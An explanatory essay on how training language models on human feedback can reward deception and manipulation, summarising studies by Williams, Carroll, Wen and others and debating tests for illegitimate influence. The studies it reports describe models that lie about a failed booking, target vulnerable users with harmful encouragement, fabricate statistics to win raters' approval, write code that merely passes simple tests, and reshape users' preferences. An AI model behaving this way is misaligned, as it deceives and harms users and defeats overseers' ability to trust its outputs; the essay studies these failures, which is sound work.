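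OpenAI's update is the clearest case from a widely used product, although it changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much the users' clicks alone contributed. Users' complaints and testers' doubts were enough to call the update a failure, without appeal to any fact beyond human judgment. OpenAI in effect gave more weight to what people think of a model after using it for a while than to what they think of one answer when they click. The clicks couldn't have settled that choice, because they were one of the two sets of human judgments being compared.

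User feedback has another bias, because people who dislike a product can leave. Suppose 40 of a service's 100 users find its jokes offensive, and 33 of those 40 stop using it. Only 7 of the remaining 67 users are offended, so the share the developer measures falls from 40% to about 10%, even though the jokes and people's opinions of them are the same.

A model can also treat a small group of users badly without much effect on its average rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge, such as to take drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but users whose profiles implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot preferred encouragement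 to act on the urge.

Even when only 2% of users were of this kind, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with such a user (0.98^50). Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. A representative panel of raters therefore doesn't protect a small group of people who like the responses that harm them.

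### Raters who don't know what they are approving

Wen and colleagues tested whether training teaches models to win approval for wrong answers. They chose two tasks whose answers they could check independently. In one, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Then 35 people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

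The researchers trained three models and sampled 250 questions for each task. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
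| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more accurate. The models made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, when they answered questions. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the few simple tests people tried.

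In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what this shows. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut the passages so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model being trained didn't have enough text to find the answer.

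When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model, the hacking disappeared, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. They add that the original study's first author had defended not showing the reward model the whole passage, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either.

The human results still show that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect. If a model can't find the right answer and isn't rewarded for finding it, it has little to learn except how to persuade.

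In a simpler case from Williams and colleagues' simulations, a user asks a chatbot to book a flight and can't see that the booking tool has failed. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because simulated users rewarded good news. When the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination.

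A perspectivist can call the lie a hack as easily as anyone else can, because users would withdraw their thumbs-up when they reached the airport. The nudge about the weather is harder to judge because the model has changed what the user wanted, so a user who stays home may never learn a fact that would change the rating.

### Preferences that a model can change

Williams and colleagues also studied this kind of influence directly, using simulated users who asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and said they were unsure. Those who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers admit the set-up is unrealistic. Each conversation was also very short, so the result is weak evidence about how the public's standards might shift over years.

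*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of the problem. The usual mathematical model of training has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for what each action leads to, and one fixed reward function. The paper adds the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The same event can therefore be good according to one of a person's reward functions and bad according to another.

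In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first one −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the total of Bob's ratings will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best under both Bob's original reward function and his later one.

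They also define a policy as influencing someone if that person's states of mind develop differently, or with different probabilities, than they would have if the system had done nothing. They prove that, in a simple class of cases, maximizing satisfaction at each moment always favors influence if the period is long enough and the changed person can be more satisfied on average than the unchanged one. The jokes fit this pattern because a public that minds nothing is the easiest to please.

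Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that a developer could give the system. The table shows what each would mean for Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Goal | Whose judgment counts | What the system does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it looks three or more steps ahead |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Converts him |
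| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob's as it would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but the system may not influence him | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | That of whichever Bob the developer considers right | Depends on the developer's choice |
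| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob's, compared with doing nothing | Leaves him alone |

They regard standard RLHF as similar to the final-reward goal, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Most of the goals protect Bob, but his case is easy. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence seems good. Bob might hate his first sessions of physiotherapy, for example, and later be glad of them. The developer can't tell from the numbers whether an influence is legitimate, and so needs some other test.

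### Tests for illegitimate influence

One test is to judge the new jokes by people's earlier attitudes. The public of a year ago would have found them more offensive than the old ones, so the drop to 10% counts as a hack. But the same test would have preserved the standards of every earlier public, including one that took offense at any mention of interracial marriage. If Bob had started as a believer, a system with the initial-reward goal would have kept him one. The goal also doesn't always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition turns him into a poet, and he then hates being one.

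People's *later* attitudes are a worse test, because any influence passes if it leaves people content with it. Privacy lawyers worry about the same circularity.

The developer could instead ask people who never heard the jokes. If 45% of them object, compared with 10% of similar people who did hear them, the jokes probably account for most of the difference. This is the most practical test, because a developer can withhold a new feature from some users and survey both groups. But attitudes that develop without the AI aren't neutral, since advertisers and comedians shape them too. The test would also count against a model that changed people's attitudes by teaching them where an ugly nickname came from. And once nearly everyone uses a model, or hears its jokes from friends, there is no unexposed group to survey.

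Making the system shortsighted removes its incentive to change people for later gain, but not its incentive to exploit them now. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets immediate clicks but reduces trust over time. Only a system that takes long-term effects into account would avoid it.

*Informed* attitudes are more promising. The developer could tell people that a year of such jokes had probably made them less sensitive, and ask again. If the share who objected rose from 10% to 35%, most of the earlier drop in objections would have disappeared once people knew its cause. However, someone can know why they stopped minding a joke and still not mind it. The developer also has to decide which facts people need to hear, which is as hard as deciding which conditions make someone a suitable judge of rudeness.

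*Reflective* attitudes are those that people would hold after thinking the matter through. Carroll and colleagues treat them as a privileged reward and cite Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But reflection has to start from the attitudes people already have. If two similar groups think carefully about the jokes, one after a year of hearing them and one without, they may reach different conclusions, and the developer would be back to the original problem of choosing between them. Reflection is a better test if both groups reach the same conclusion.

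Carroll and colleagues' proposal, ParetoUD, avoids that choice. It allows only policies that every possible version of a person would find at least as good as having no system. Among these, it picks one that no other policy could improve on for some versions without being worse for others. This rules out the harsher jokes, because people who haven't been exposed to them would rather not have them. But it also rules out a model that would persuade a bigot to give up racist jokes, if the bigot's present self would rather keep them. When the possible versions of a person disagree enough, the only policy ParetoUD allows is to do nothing.

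These tests are all about which attitudes should count. Another approach is to look at how the attitudes changed. People might accept a change that came from learning how a joke affects others, but not one that came from hearing it 500 times. Carroll and colleagues express such preferences only indirectly in their mathematics, and they suggest letting reward functions score the change from one state of mind to another.

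Preferences about influence can change too, and a public that has grown used to the jokes may also have stopped caring how that happened. Good influence also doesn't always work through reasons. People often become kinder by spending time with kind friends. Still, a developer can ask users whether they want the influence before it begins. If most users said before the launch that they didn't want a joke-writing model to make them harder to offend, the later drop to 10% would be a result they had rejected in advance.
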